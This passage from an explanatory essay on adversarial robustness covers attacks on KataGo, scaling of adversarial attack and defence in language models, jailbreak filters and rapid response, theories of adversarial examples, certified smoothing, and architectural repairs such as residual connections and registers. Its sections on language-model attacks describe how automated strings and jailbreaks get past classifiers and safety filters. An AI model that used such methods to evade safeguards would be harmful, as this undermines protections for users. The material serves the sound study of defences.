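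The figures of 5% and 26% also understate how much computing power the attacks took relative to the repairs, because the total for the defended program apparently includes KataGo's original training, which taught it to play Go. Within the nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computing power, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust. They suggest finding attacks with less computing power, for example by attacking a network's internal activations, or helping the network learn a more general lesson from each example.

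The nine-round program was still vulnerable after playing 18% of its additional games against attackers, a much larger share than the 0.08% of practice games that defenders of the data engine can reasonably call small. Something in how the program learns keeps it from forming the general concept of a ring that can be captured, which amateurs pick up easily.

We don't know what causes the vulnerability. It probably isn't convolution, because the vision transformer was vulnerable too, although a much deeper transformer or another architecture might do better. Another team combined convolution with a transformer and got a program that was more robust but still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against a copy of itself may never explore positions that both misjudge. The nine rounds of training tested that idea only partly, since 82% of the games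 were still self-play. Training a population of different players might be a better test, and Tseng and colleagues recommend trying it.

### Attack and defence in language models

The Go experiments test a few attackers against a few defences. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) studied how the outcome changes as both sides use more compute. They used two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with sizes from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the models classified text, for instance as spam or not spam, and an automated attack added a short string to make them give the wrong answer. The attack success rate is the share of previously correct answers that the attack turned into errors.

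Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, an attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Using more computing power for the attack raised its success rate smoothly, with no sign of a point at which a model became safe.

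Howe and colleagues then ran a loop that closely resembles a data engine. In each round they attacked the current model, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. After five rounds, or 1,000 attacked examples, the attacks' success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas Bunzel found that accuracy on ordinary images fell. Larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones but more computing power.

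Howe and colleagues tested the trained models against attacks that differed from those used in training. Models that had trained on a strong attack also resisted a weaker one. All the training attacks had placed the added text at the end of the message. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, no model was reliably protected. A person who had learned to ignore gibberish at the end of an email would ignore it at the beginning too, so even the large models had learned something narrower than ignoring gibberish.

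The comparison of costs is less favourable still. Let $A$ be the computing power an attacker needs for a 2% success rate, and $D$ the computing power the defender has spent on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

$$A\propto D^{\,s},\qquad s<1$$

so if both sides double their spending, the attacker gains. With an invented value of $s=0.5$, a defender would have to spend four times as much to double the attacker's costs.

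However, after the same amount of adversarial training, larger models take more compute to attack than smaller ones. Howe and colleagues raise the possibility that, if this trend continues as models grow, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. Their adversarially trained models had at most about 12 billion parameters, and they tested few attacks and only one kind of defence. Their attackers also made a new string for each message. An attacker who found one string that worked on many messages would need less compute for each success.

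A 2% success rate may not be low enough, either. If each message an attacker sent had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 35 messages would more likely than not succeed. A company can tolerate a little more spam, but a chatbot has failed if it gives even one useful answer about building a weapon.

### Filters and fast repairs

Developers can also leave a chatbot unchanged and add a separate classifier that screens requests and answers. Howe and colleagues think that the companies with the most advanced models probably use such filters. Most of the models they attacked were classifiers, so their results are relevant to these filters. With a filter in place, an attacker needs one prompt that gets past it and still makes the chatbot produce a harmful answer. But the filter is also a neural network, so an attacker can search for its failures in the same way.

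Filters also refuse some harmless requests, and harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter blocks 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. For every harmful request it blocks, it refuses about 105 harmless ones. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but also refuse more ordinary users, so a filter's success rate against attacks means little without its rate of false refusals.

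In October 2025, researchers reported that adaptive attacks had broken most of the published language model defences they tested.

If new attacks keep appearing, a company can try to defend against each one quickly. In this approach, called rapid response, the company watches for new jailbreaks and trains its model or filter on examples of each, preferably including variations nobody has used yet. The finding that fixed attacks are easy to defend against supports this approach. KataGo's developer did something similar in February 2024 by adding the latest attacks to the training games, but the new cyclic attacker still beat the May version.

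Whether such a race is acceptable depends on how fast each side moves. If attackers need 30 days to find a new jailbreak after each repair, and the company needs three days to notice and repair it, the model is open to attack for 3 days out of every 33, or 9% of the time. Halving the repair time would reduce that to about 5%. Making attacks ten times harder to find would reduce it to 1%, so a patch can be valuable even if it never removes the cause. But the calculation assumes that the company notices each jailbreak, and attackers, unlike ordinary users who get bad answers, have every reason not to report what they find.

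## Do we know why adversarial examples exist, and has the answer produced a cure?

If a company knew why its model was vulnerable, it might be able to remove the cause instead of fixing jailbreaks one at a time. Researchers have looked for such a cause longest in image classifiers, where a change too small to notice can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one. Since 2014 they have proposed at least five causes, each with its own remedy. All five have some supporting evidence, but none has led to a cure.

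An artificial example helps explain several of the proposals. Suppose every picture has 10,000 pixels. A faint pattern in cat pictures raises half of the pixels by 1 and lowers the other half by 1, and dog pictures contain the reverse pattern. Random noise, typically about 5 per pixel, hides the pattern from people. A program can still detect it by flipping the sign of the pixels that the cat pattern lowers and then adding up all the pixels. The total is about 10,000 for a cat and −10,000 for a dog. Noise shifts the total by only about 500, because random ups and downs mostly cancel.

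### Are networks too linear?

An attacker who knows the pattern can change each pixel by 2 in the direction that lowers the total. Each change is smaller than the noise, but together they lower a cat image's total by 20,000, so the program labels it "dog". Random changes of the same size would typically shift the total by only 200.

The program is linear, which means that it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are $n$ inputs, the weights have an average size of $m$, and the attacker may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is

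$$\varepsilon\,m\,n$$

The shift in a linear model's output grows with the number of inputs changed, even though no single change gets bigger. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that neural networks fail for the same reason, since engineers build them from nearly linear parts, which are easier to train. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity.

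"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the idea that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. It used a single-step attack that moves every pixel by the same amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the best possible attack on a linear model and should work poorly on a strongly non-linear one. The attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits. The linear account also explains why an attack on one network often fools another, since networks trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights.

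The implied remedy is a less linear network. Goodfellow and colleagues tried one whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored example. It still misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary digits. Such units generalise poorly because they don't recognise a digit that has moved or changed shape much. The researchers also tried deeper networks of this kind, but every one that resisted the attack did badly even on its training data.

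*Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) proposed making networks less linear by pushing their units into a range where further input barely changes their output. But in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) noted that less linear classifiers had not proved more robust.

The linear explanation had problems too. A typical network divides the space of possible images into many regions and is exactly linear within each one. The explanation seems to require that an image and its attacked version lie in the same region, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they don't. It also found that the network was more non-linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The paper concludes that the explanation's basic assumption is false. That may be too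 strong, because a network can behave almost linearly across many regions if its slope changes little from one to the next. Either way, many tiny changes can still add up to a large one.

The linear account's lasting contribution was a way to make attacks with little computation, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried adding random noise to the training images, but the network still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits. Random noise almost never lines up with the network's weights, so training on it rarely exposes the network to the changes an attacker would choose.

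### Patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people

Ilyas and colleagues gave a different explanation, in which the network is doing exactly what its training rewards. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]>0$$

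It is robust if this remains true after the most damaging allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\big]>0$$

In the artificial pictures, the hidden pattern is an extremely useful feature that is robust to changes of 0.5 per pixel but not to changes of 2. Ilyas and colleagues claim that real photographs are full of useful features that tiny changes can reverse. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor an ear or a tail over an invisible pattern that predicts the label equally well.

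Their main experiment used the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and went as follows:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original photographs.
2. They took each training photograph, for example of a dog, and picked a class at random, say "cat".
3. They altered the photograph imperceptibly until the network classified it as a cat.
4. They changed its label to "cat", so the new training set looked almost entirely mislabelled to a person.
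5. They trained a new network from scratch on these photographs and labels.
6. They tested the new network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

The new network got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing, even though it had never trained on a correctly labelled set of cats. The alterations must have contained something that real photographs of cats also contain. If they had only exploited quirks of the first network, the second could not have learned anything about real cats from them.

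The alterations might have made the dogs look very slightly like cats in ways a person could recognise, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a harder version of the experiment. They moved every label on by one class, so that all the dogs became "frogs". The visible features now consistently matched the wrong labels, and a network that relied on them would do badly on real photographs. The new network still classified 43.7% of real photographs correctly.

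If this account is correct, collecting more ordinary photographs won't help, because the invisible patterns predict the label in new photographs too. The remedy has to discourage the network from using them, which adversarial training does by changing the objective. The account also explains why robust networks lose accuracy on ordinary images, since they stop using informative patterns.

Later work has disputed how much this account explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the invisible patterns were as useful as ordinary image features, a network should learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of these patterns are small parts of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, it would be hard to remove the fragile features without damaging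 the meaningful ones.

Some attacks don't use fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues mention a set of attacked images, built by Preetum Nakkiran, from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls attacks of this kind "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. An objective that removed every fragile feature might still leave these bugs.

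### Does robust learning need more examples?

The program in the artificial example was given the hidden pattern, but a network has to learn it from labelled pictures. The simplest method is to use a single cat picture, noise included, as the list of weights. The program then classifies more than 99.9% of new pictures correctly. But the noise makes the weights about four times as large on average as the true pattern's, so an attacker can shift the total further. Changing each pixel by 0.5 now shifts it by about 20,000 and flips nearly every answer. If the program instead averages ten labelled pictures, much of the noise cancels. The same attack then shifts the total by about 7,500, and about 99% of answers stay correct.

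Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved a general version of this result. They took pictures with $d$ pixels and set the noise so that one example was enough for ordinary accuracy. Learning to resist changes of $\varepsilon$ per pixel then takes a number of examples roughly proportional to

$$\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$$

Quadrupling the number of pixels therefore doubles the number of examples needed. With far fewer examples, no learning method does noticeably better under attack than guessing. A better objective or architecture can't overcome this limit, because the examples don't contain enough information.

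Schmidt and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. They trained a network adversarially until it classified nearly all of its training images correctly under attack. On new images, it classified only 47% correctly under attack, but about 87% without an attack. Ilyas and colleagues regard this shortage of data as a consequence of their own account, because a network that has to ignore fragile features gets less information from each image.

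Adding data has worked better than most other remedies. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their record-setting CIFAR-10 network on 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the number in the original training set. Their projections still show robustness levelling off, so a shortage of training data is probably not the whole explanation.

*It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of later work, reports that the shortage also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues found one exception. In pictures where every pixel is either black or white, a network can first round each pixel to the nearer of the two, which erases any small change. With this step, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning. A layer that did this gave nearly the best robustness known at the time against moderate attacks on handwritten digits, which are almost purely black and white. This architectural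 fix removes a cause completely, but it relies on the wide gap between black and white, and colour photographs have no such gap between allowed values.

### Does a smooth fit need more parameters?

A network may also be vulnerable because it is too small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied networks that fit their training examples smoothly, so that a small change to the input can't change the output much. Fitting $n$ examples takes roughly $n$ parameters. Keeping the output steady in all $d$ directions around each example takes about $d$ times as many. For a network with $p$ parameters, the steepest slope has to be at least about

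$$\sqrt{\frac{n\,d}{p}}$$

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so a smooth fit would take about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. This is only a rough guide, because the theorem applies to networks that fit noisy labels very closely and to data that varies in every direction. Photographs vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows.

The theorem shows that a small network can't be smooth, so the remedy is a larger one, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will make a large network smooth. The larger language models that Howe and colleagues tested were not reliably harder to attack, so size may be necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

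Bubeck and Sellke's law also complicates the case for more data. A network would need almost a trillion parameters to fit noisy labels on 300 million images both closely and smoothly. Engineers can avoid this requirement by not fitting every label so closely.

Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, extended the theory to any data within a bounded range. They found that once the number of examples grows faster than exponentially with the number of dimensions, no network of any size can fit the worst kinds of data smoothly. This second limit is proportional to $n^{1/d}$, which is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10, so it has little practical effect there. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), others have since extended such results from squared error to the losses commonly used for classifiers.

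### Do features share too little space?

More recently, Nelson Elhage and colleagues suggested in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that superposition could cause adversarial examples. Superposition means packing more features into a layer of a network than the layer has dimensions. Each layer represents an image as a list of numbers, or a point in space, and many researchers believe that a feature such as "has wheels" corresponds to a direction in that space. A layer with two numbers has room for two features at right angles, so a third has to overlap with at least one of them.

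If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf v_i$ and strength $a_i$, and each direction has length one, then a network that reads off feature $j$ gets

$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(\mathbf v_j\cdot\mathbf v_i)$$

The measured value of a feature such as "has wheels" includes interference from other active features that overlap with it. This interference is usually small because an ordinary image activates few features at once. But suppose "has wheels" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 100 other features. An attacker who activates all of them at a strength of 0.2 adds $100\times0.2\times0.05=1$ to the value for "has wheels", as if the picture clearly showed wheels. The attacker can do the same at the next layer.

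Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this on small artificial networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. When they changed the data so that the networks packed in more features, the networks generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training made the networks pack in fewer features. Networks with the same amount of packing could still differ in robustness, so packing didn't explain everything.

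Nobody can measure superposition directly in a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured it indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate a network's activity into features, on ordinary and robust versions of the same classifier. The robust versions' activity was easier to reconstruct, which suggests less superposition, though adversarial training may simplify a network in other ways too. The more important question is whether reducing superposition in a real network makes it robust, but they could not test this because they had no way to reduce it.

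Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues made the account more precise in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025). In a simple artificial network, they calculated from the feature directions exactly how an attacker should change the input. An ordinary attack algorithm that did not use the theory found nearly the same changes, with a match of 0.92 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means an identical direction and 0 means no relation. When they gave the network enough room for every feature, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

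Their theory also explains why attacks transfer. When features often occur together, networks arrange them in particular ways, so networks trained on strongly correlated data end up with similar overlaps. In the artificial networks, 98% of attacks transferred when the data forced the same arrangement, compared with 5% when the data left the arrangement free.

The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer and tested whether overlaps between the classes predicted an attack's side effects, such as a lower score for "horse" when a truck image is altered to be classified as a car. The correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. It fell to 0.16 with ten dimensions, but attacks still succeeded. Overlap between the output classes therefore can't be the main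 weakness of the ten-dimensional network, although features may overlap in its earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and accept that there are other causes.

The obvious architectural fix is to give every feature its own dimension, but this would take far more computation. The language model Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a representation with 4,096 dimensions, so giving even just the tokens their own dimensions would take a layer more than 30 times as wide. Gorton and Lewis suspect an unavoidable trade-off, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one. Stevinson and colleagues found that weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, squeezed features into fewer dimensions and made attacks follow the overlaps between features more closely. A similar penalty improved Sagawa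 and Hashimoto's results on rare groups of images, so a fix for one failure might make another worse.

### A guarantee that doesn't need a cause

Engineers can protect a classifier without knowing why it is vulnerable. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit will change the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the proof for a method that works with any classifier. It makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise of size $\sigma$ to every colour value, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the most common answer has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no attack smaller than

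$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the result. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a distance on the bell curve, so $\Phi^{-1}(0.5)=0$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)\approx1.28$. The size of an attack is the square root of the sum of its squared changes, with colour values running from 0 to 1.

Take $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$. Then

$$R=0.25\times(1.28+1.28)\approx0.64$$

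The proof uses the worst case among classifiers that give the right answer on 90% of noisy copies, which is a classifier with a flat boundary directly in the attacker's path. An attack of size 0.5 moves the noisy copies towards that boundary and lowers the share of right answers from 90% to about 61%, which is still a majority. At size 0.64 the share falls to 50%. Any other classifier with the same 90% does at least as well, so the guarantee covers every attack smaller than 0.64, including adaptive attacks and ones that nobody has invented yet.

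The limit is fairly small. An attack of size 0.64 could change every colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 3 steps out of 255, whereas the usual test allows 8. In a full-size photograph with 150,000 colour values, the same attack could change each value by less than half a step. Adding more noise extends the guarantee but also hides the object. Cohen and colleagues measured this trade-off on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

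| Noise $\sigma$ | Correct on unaltered images | Size of attack covered | Correct, with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

The method also has to estimate the probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues classified 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph on a 2019 computer and left a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong. Faster chips shorten the time but don't reduce the number of copies needed. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the method can't guarantee that answer against attacks larger than about $4\sigma$. An answer without a guarantee needs only about 100 copies.

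Later researchers enlarged the certified radius by combining smoothing with adversarial training, and adapted the noise to other shapes of attack, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), which also mentions a series of negative results. The original proof implies that, with this kind of noise, nobody can certify a larger radius from the probabilities alone. The guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rotates the picture, and it doesn't directly apply to a jailbreak, where the attacker adds whole words. It also ensures only that the answer won't change, so a wrong answer can be certified too.

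### When would more data be enough?

With the artificial pictures, whether more data helps depends on the size of the attack. Ten examples are enough to resist changes of 0.5 per pixel, without a new objective. Against changes of 2, no number of examples helps a program that relies on the pattern, because it would fail even if it had learned the pattern exactly. Suppose the pictures also contained a visible shape that identified the animal 90% of the time. Ordinary training would still lead the program to rely on the pattern, and more unaltered pictures would reinforce this. An objective that penalised vulnerability would lead it to rely on the shape instead, but its accuracy on unaltered pictures would then fall to 90%.

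Another experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows that real data can also contain a robust solution. They trained a network adversarially. For each CIFAR-10 photograph, they took an unrelated photograph and altered it until it produced the same response in the robust network's last internal layer as the original had. The altered photographs kept mainly the features that the robust network used. A network trained on them in the ordinary way classified 48% of mildly attacked images correctly, compared with 4% after ordinary training on the original photographs and 82% after adversarial training.

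Defenders of the data engine can fairly say that better data made the network more robust with no change to its objective or architecture. But Ilyas and colleagues could make that data only because they already had a network trained with a different objective, and a fleet of cameras collecting ordinary scenes would not have produced it.

Several causes may also operate in the same network, which makes it harder to confirm any one of them by removing it. An attacker uses whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input. Suppose overlapping features allow an attack of size 0.5 and fragile patterns allow one of size 0.6. Eliminating the overlap would force the attacker to make a change only 20% larger, and engineers might wrongly conclude that overlap was not a cause. They would see the full benefit of eliminating it only after fixing the fragile patterns too.

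## When has changing the architecture or the objective removed a failure?

Researchers have removed several failures by redesigning the network, although nobody has eliminated adversarial examples. They sometimes found the fix before they could fully explain the failure. In the clearest cases, they trained the old and new designs on the same data, so more data can't explain the improvement.

### Deep networks that trained worse than shallow ones

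By 2015 the best image classifiers had 16 to 30 layers. Adding layers had usually made them more accurate, but beyond a certain depth accuracy fell. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, trained two ordinary convolutional networks on ImageNet. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of new photographs, and the 34-layer network 28.54%.

The deeper network made more errors on the training photographs as well as on new ones. This suggests that the problem was not the usual one of overfitting, where a network memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. More photographs are unlikely to help a network that cannot fit the ones it already has.

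The deeper network didn't lack capacity either. One could build a 34-layer network exactly as good as the 18-layer one by copying the 18 layers and having the other 16 pass on their input unchanged. Good weights therefore existed, but gradient descent did not find them, even with three times as many training steps. He and colleagues suspected that layers have difficulty learning to leave their input alone. Their remedy was a connection that carries the input $x$ around every two or three layers and adds it to whatever those layers compute, $F(x)$:

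$$y=F(x)+x$$

If all the weights in $F$ are zero, an ordinary group of layers outputs zero, but a group with this residual connection still passes the picture on, so its layers have to learn only what to change.

The error at 34 layers fell to 25.03% with no extra parameters, while the error at 18 layers stayed about the same, at 27.88%. If the diagnosis was right, the layers should also have learned to make only small changes. Kaiming He and colleagues found that the layers' responses were generally smaller than in ordinary networks, and smaller still in deeper residual networks.

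The repair does well on the tests of a root-cause fix. It worked at depths and on tasks other than those that revealed the problem. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an ordinary network with 110 layers had an error above 60%, while a residual network of the same depth had an error of 6.43%. A residual network with 1,202 layers also trained without difficulty. Its error on new images was higher, at 7.93%, which He and colleagues attribute to overfitting, a different failure. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, still use the same kind of connection. No attacker was trying to defeat the repair, so the test of an adaptive attack hardly applies.

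Kaiming He and colleagues never established why ordinary deep networks train so badly, and left the question to future work. They thought it unlikely that the training signal was fading on its way back through the layers, a well-known problem at the time, because the signal in their networks was healthy.

### Hair that stuck to the screen

StyleGAN2, an image generator from NVIDIA, produced convincing faces, but in a video of a turning head, the hair and skin texture stayed at the same pixels instead of moving with the head. *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Aittala and colleagues, 2021) traced this "texture sticking" to aliasing, a known problem in sound and image processing.

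A grid with $s$ points can represent waves of up to $s/2$ cycles. A faster wave shows up as a false, slower one. On a grid of ten points, for example, a wave of seven cycles can produce the same values as a wave of three. The false pattern depends on where the grid points lie, so it carries information about pixel positions. A generator can use that information to fix a hair's position relative to the pixels instead of the head.

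StyleGAN2 produced aliasing whenever it enlarged its internal images with imperfect filters. Functions with sharp corners, such as one that sets negative values to zero, also caused aliasing, because a sharp corner contains arbitrarily high frequencies. Karras and colleagues treated each internal image as a continuous picture sampled on a grid. They doubled the resolution before applying a sharp-cornered function, then filtered out the high frequencies and reduced the resolution again.

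If the diagnosis was right, shifting the generator's input should now simply shift the finished image. Let $g$ be the generator, $t$ a shift and $z$ the input. Colours run from −1 to 1, a range of 2, so the typical error as a share of that range is

$$\frac12\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\big(g(t(z))-t(g(z))\big)^2\big]}$$

Karras and colleagues reported this error on a logarithmic scale, but the table below gives it as a percentage. The table also gives the FID, a measure of how much generated images differ as a group from real ones (lower is better). Each row includes the changes from the rows above it.

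| Network | Error after a shift | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 with an input that can shift | 15.4% | 4.79 |
| Random noise inputs removed | 16.2% | 4.54 |
| Simpler overall design | 10.6% | 5.21 |
| Margins around the image, better filters for enlarging | 5.9% | 6.02 |
| Filters around the sharp-cornered functions | 3.0% | 6.35 |
| Stronger filtering in all but the last layers | 0.64% | 4.78 |
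| Filters tuned for each layer, plus an adjustable input | 0.07% | 4.62 |

The noise inputs are random numbers that StyleGAN2 adds at every pixel to vary fine detail. Removing them before making the other changes made no difference, because the network could still get pixel positions from many other sources. But when Karras and colleagues put them back into the finished network, the error rose from 0.07% to 6%. Testing the possible causes one at a time would therefore have wrongly ruled out the noise inputs. Image quality also got worse halfway through the repair, so another team might have abandoned it at that point.

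The finished generator, StyleGAN3, had similar success on six collections of images, including faces, animals and beaches. For large, loosely framed photographs of faces, the error fell from 16% to 0.08%, and image quality improved slightly. Training had an effect somewhat like an attack on the network, because it amplified even faint traces of the pixel grid. Ordinary high-quality filters were too weak, and the new ones had to reduce unwanted waves by a factor of more than 100,000.

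StyleGAN3 took 42% longer to train, and it may have introduced a new flaw. *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022) reports finding faint bands, often on the skin, in nearly every image in a hand-picked StyleGAN3 collection, but not in StyleGAN2 images. Teeth also still fail to turn with the head. Karras and colleagues had not changed the discriminator, the second network that evaluates the generator's images during training, and they suspect it causes the teeth problem.

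### Image patches used as memory

A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each one by a list of numbers called a token. An extra token summarises the whole picture, and attention lets every token collect information from the others. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images, about 2% of patch tokens had values roughly ten times as large as the rest. These tokens mostly represented empty background and appeared as bright spots on maps of the model's attention. As a result, a program that uses such maps to find objects did badly.

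Darcet and colleagues proposed that large models learn which patches are redundant, such as a piece of sky next to more sky, and reuse their tokens to store information about the whole picture. If so, an outlier token should contain little information about its own patch and a lot about the picture. To test this, they trained simple classifiers on single tokens. The classifiers identified an ordinary token's position in the picture 41.7% of the time, but an outlier's only 22.8% of the time. In photographs of aircraft, however, they identified the type of plane 79.1% of the time from an outlier token and only 17.1% of the time from an ordinary one.

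The remedy was to add a few blank tokens, called registers, which the network can use as memory and which engineers discard at the end. Four registers add less than 2% to the computation. They removed the outliers from the patches in DINOv2, in DeiT-III, which learns from labels, and in OpenCLIP, which learns from captions. The network now stored information about the whole picture in the registers instead of taking over patches to hold it. In an experiment with one register, that register could be used to identify aircraft correctly 71.1% of the time, nearly as often as the outliers in a network without registers (73.3%).

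Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, repeated much of this work. They confirmed that registers clean up DINOv2's attention maps and slightly improve its accuracy, but found that the explanation doesn't hold everywhere. Outliers also appeared in some small models, and in one transformer that processes images at several scales, outlier tokens were less useful than ordinary ones for classifying the whole image. The team concluded that the origin of the outliers remains unclear. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) gets closer to the origin with a method that edits the activity of the neurons that create the outliers and requires no retraining.

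Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, argue that the outliers were only a symptom. They checked whether the patch most similar to the summary token lay on the main object. It did in 68.4% of images for an ordinary convolutional network but only 42.7% for a vision transformer, and registers did not help. The table compares this test with Darcet and colleagues' object-finding test.

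| Test | Model | Without registers | With registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects found without labels | DINOv2 | 35.3% | 55.4% |
| | DeiT-III | 11.7% | 27.1% |
| | OpenCLIP | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| Most similar patch lies on the object | Transformer trained with labels | 42.7% | 41.5% |
| | OpenCLIP | 39.8% | 37.6% |

Shi and colleagues argue that the network can spread information about a small object over the large background because the objective labels only the whole picture and attention reaches every patch. To test this, they limited attention to small neighbourhoods. The most similar patch then lay on the object in 59.8% of images, up from 50.1%, but classification accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%. Their final proposal changes how the network forms its summary token, and they report improvements on 12 benchmarks.

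Registers therefore removed the cause of patch tokens with enormous values, but only part of the cause of a broader failure, in which patch tokens don't represent what their patches show. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) adds that a cleaner attention map may be less informative. If the summary token draws mainly on the registers, the map of its attention to patches leaves out most of the information it used.

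Patch features also deteriorate in another way as models grow and train for longer. *DINOv3* (2025) addresses this by adding a loss to the objective, called Gram anchoring, that keeps the similarities between patches close to those in an earlier version of the model. DINOv3's feature maps are much cleaner than DINOv2's. But when *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant of Gram anchoring, a smaller model became much better at matching the same point across different views, while a larger one showed no consistent improvement on that task.

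### Attention that goes to the first token

Language models do something similar with text. Each attention head, one of many small units that collect information from earlier tokens, gives token $i$ a score $s_i$ and turns the scores into weights:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An attention head's weights are always positive and add up to one, so the head must assign its full weight even when no token is relevant. That weight often goes to the first token of the text, which researchers call an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a model from Alibaba's Qwen team, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

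Qiu and colleagues added a gate after each head. If $Y$ is the information the head has collected, the gated output is

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW)$$

where $X$ represents the current token, $W$ contains the gate's weights, and $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A gate near zero silences the head, which no longer has to direct its attention to a harmless token. The first token's average share fell to 4.8%.

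Adding the gates slowed the model by less than 2% and improved most benchmark scores. In a model with 15 billion parameters, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Gated models also did better on texts longer than those in training, and they trained stably at a learning rate that made ordinary models fail. These gains don't prove that sinks were harmful, because a gate also lets the network compute things it couldn't before, and Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to that.

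It is also unclear whether a sink is a fault. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes sinks as a learned way of routing information, whose usefulness depends on the lengths of the training texts. Sinks usually occur together with a few enormous internal values, and gating reduces both. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found a largest value of 17,536 in a small language model and 378 in a gated version of it. Gating's effect on both is only tentative evidence of a shared cause, because *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* shows that a different change, to the way a network rescales its internal values, suppresses the enormous values but leaves the sinks in place. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces the enormous values to a single layer and criticises earlier explanations for concentrating on attention.

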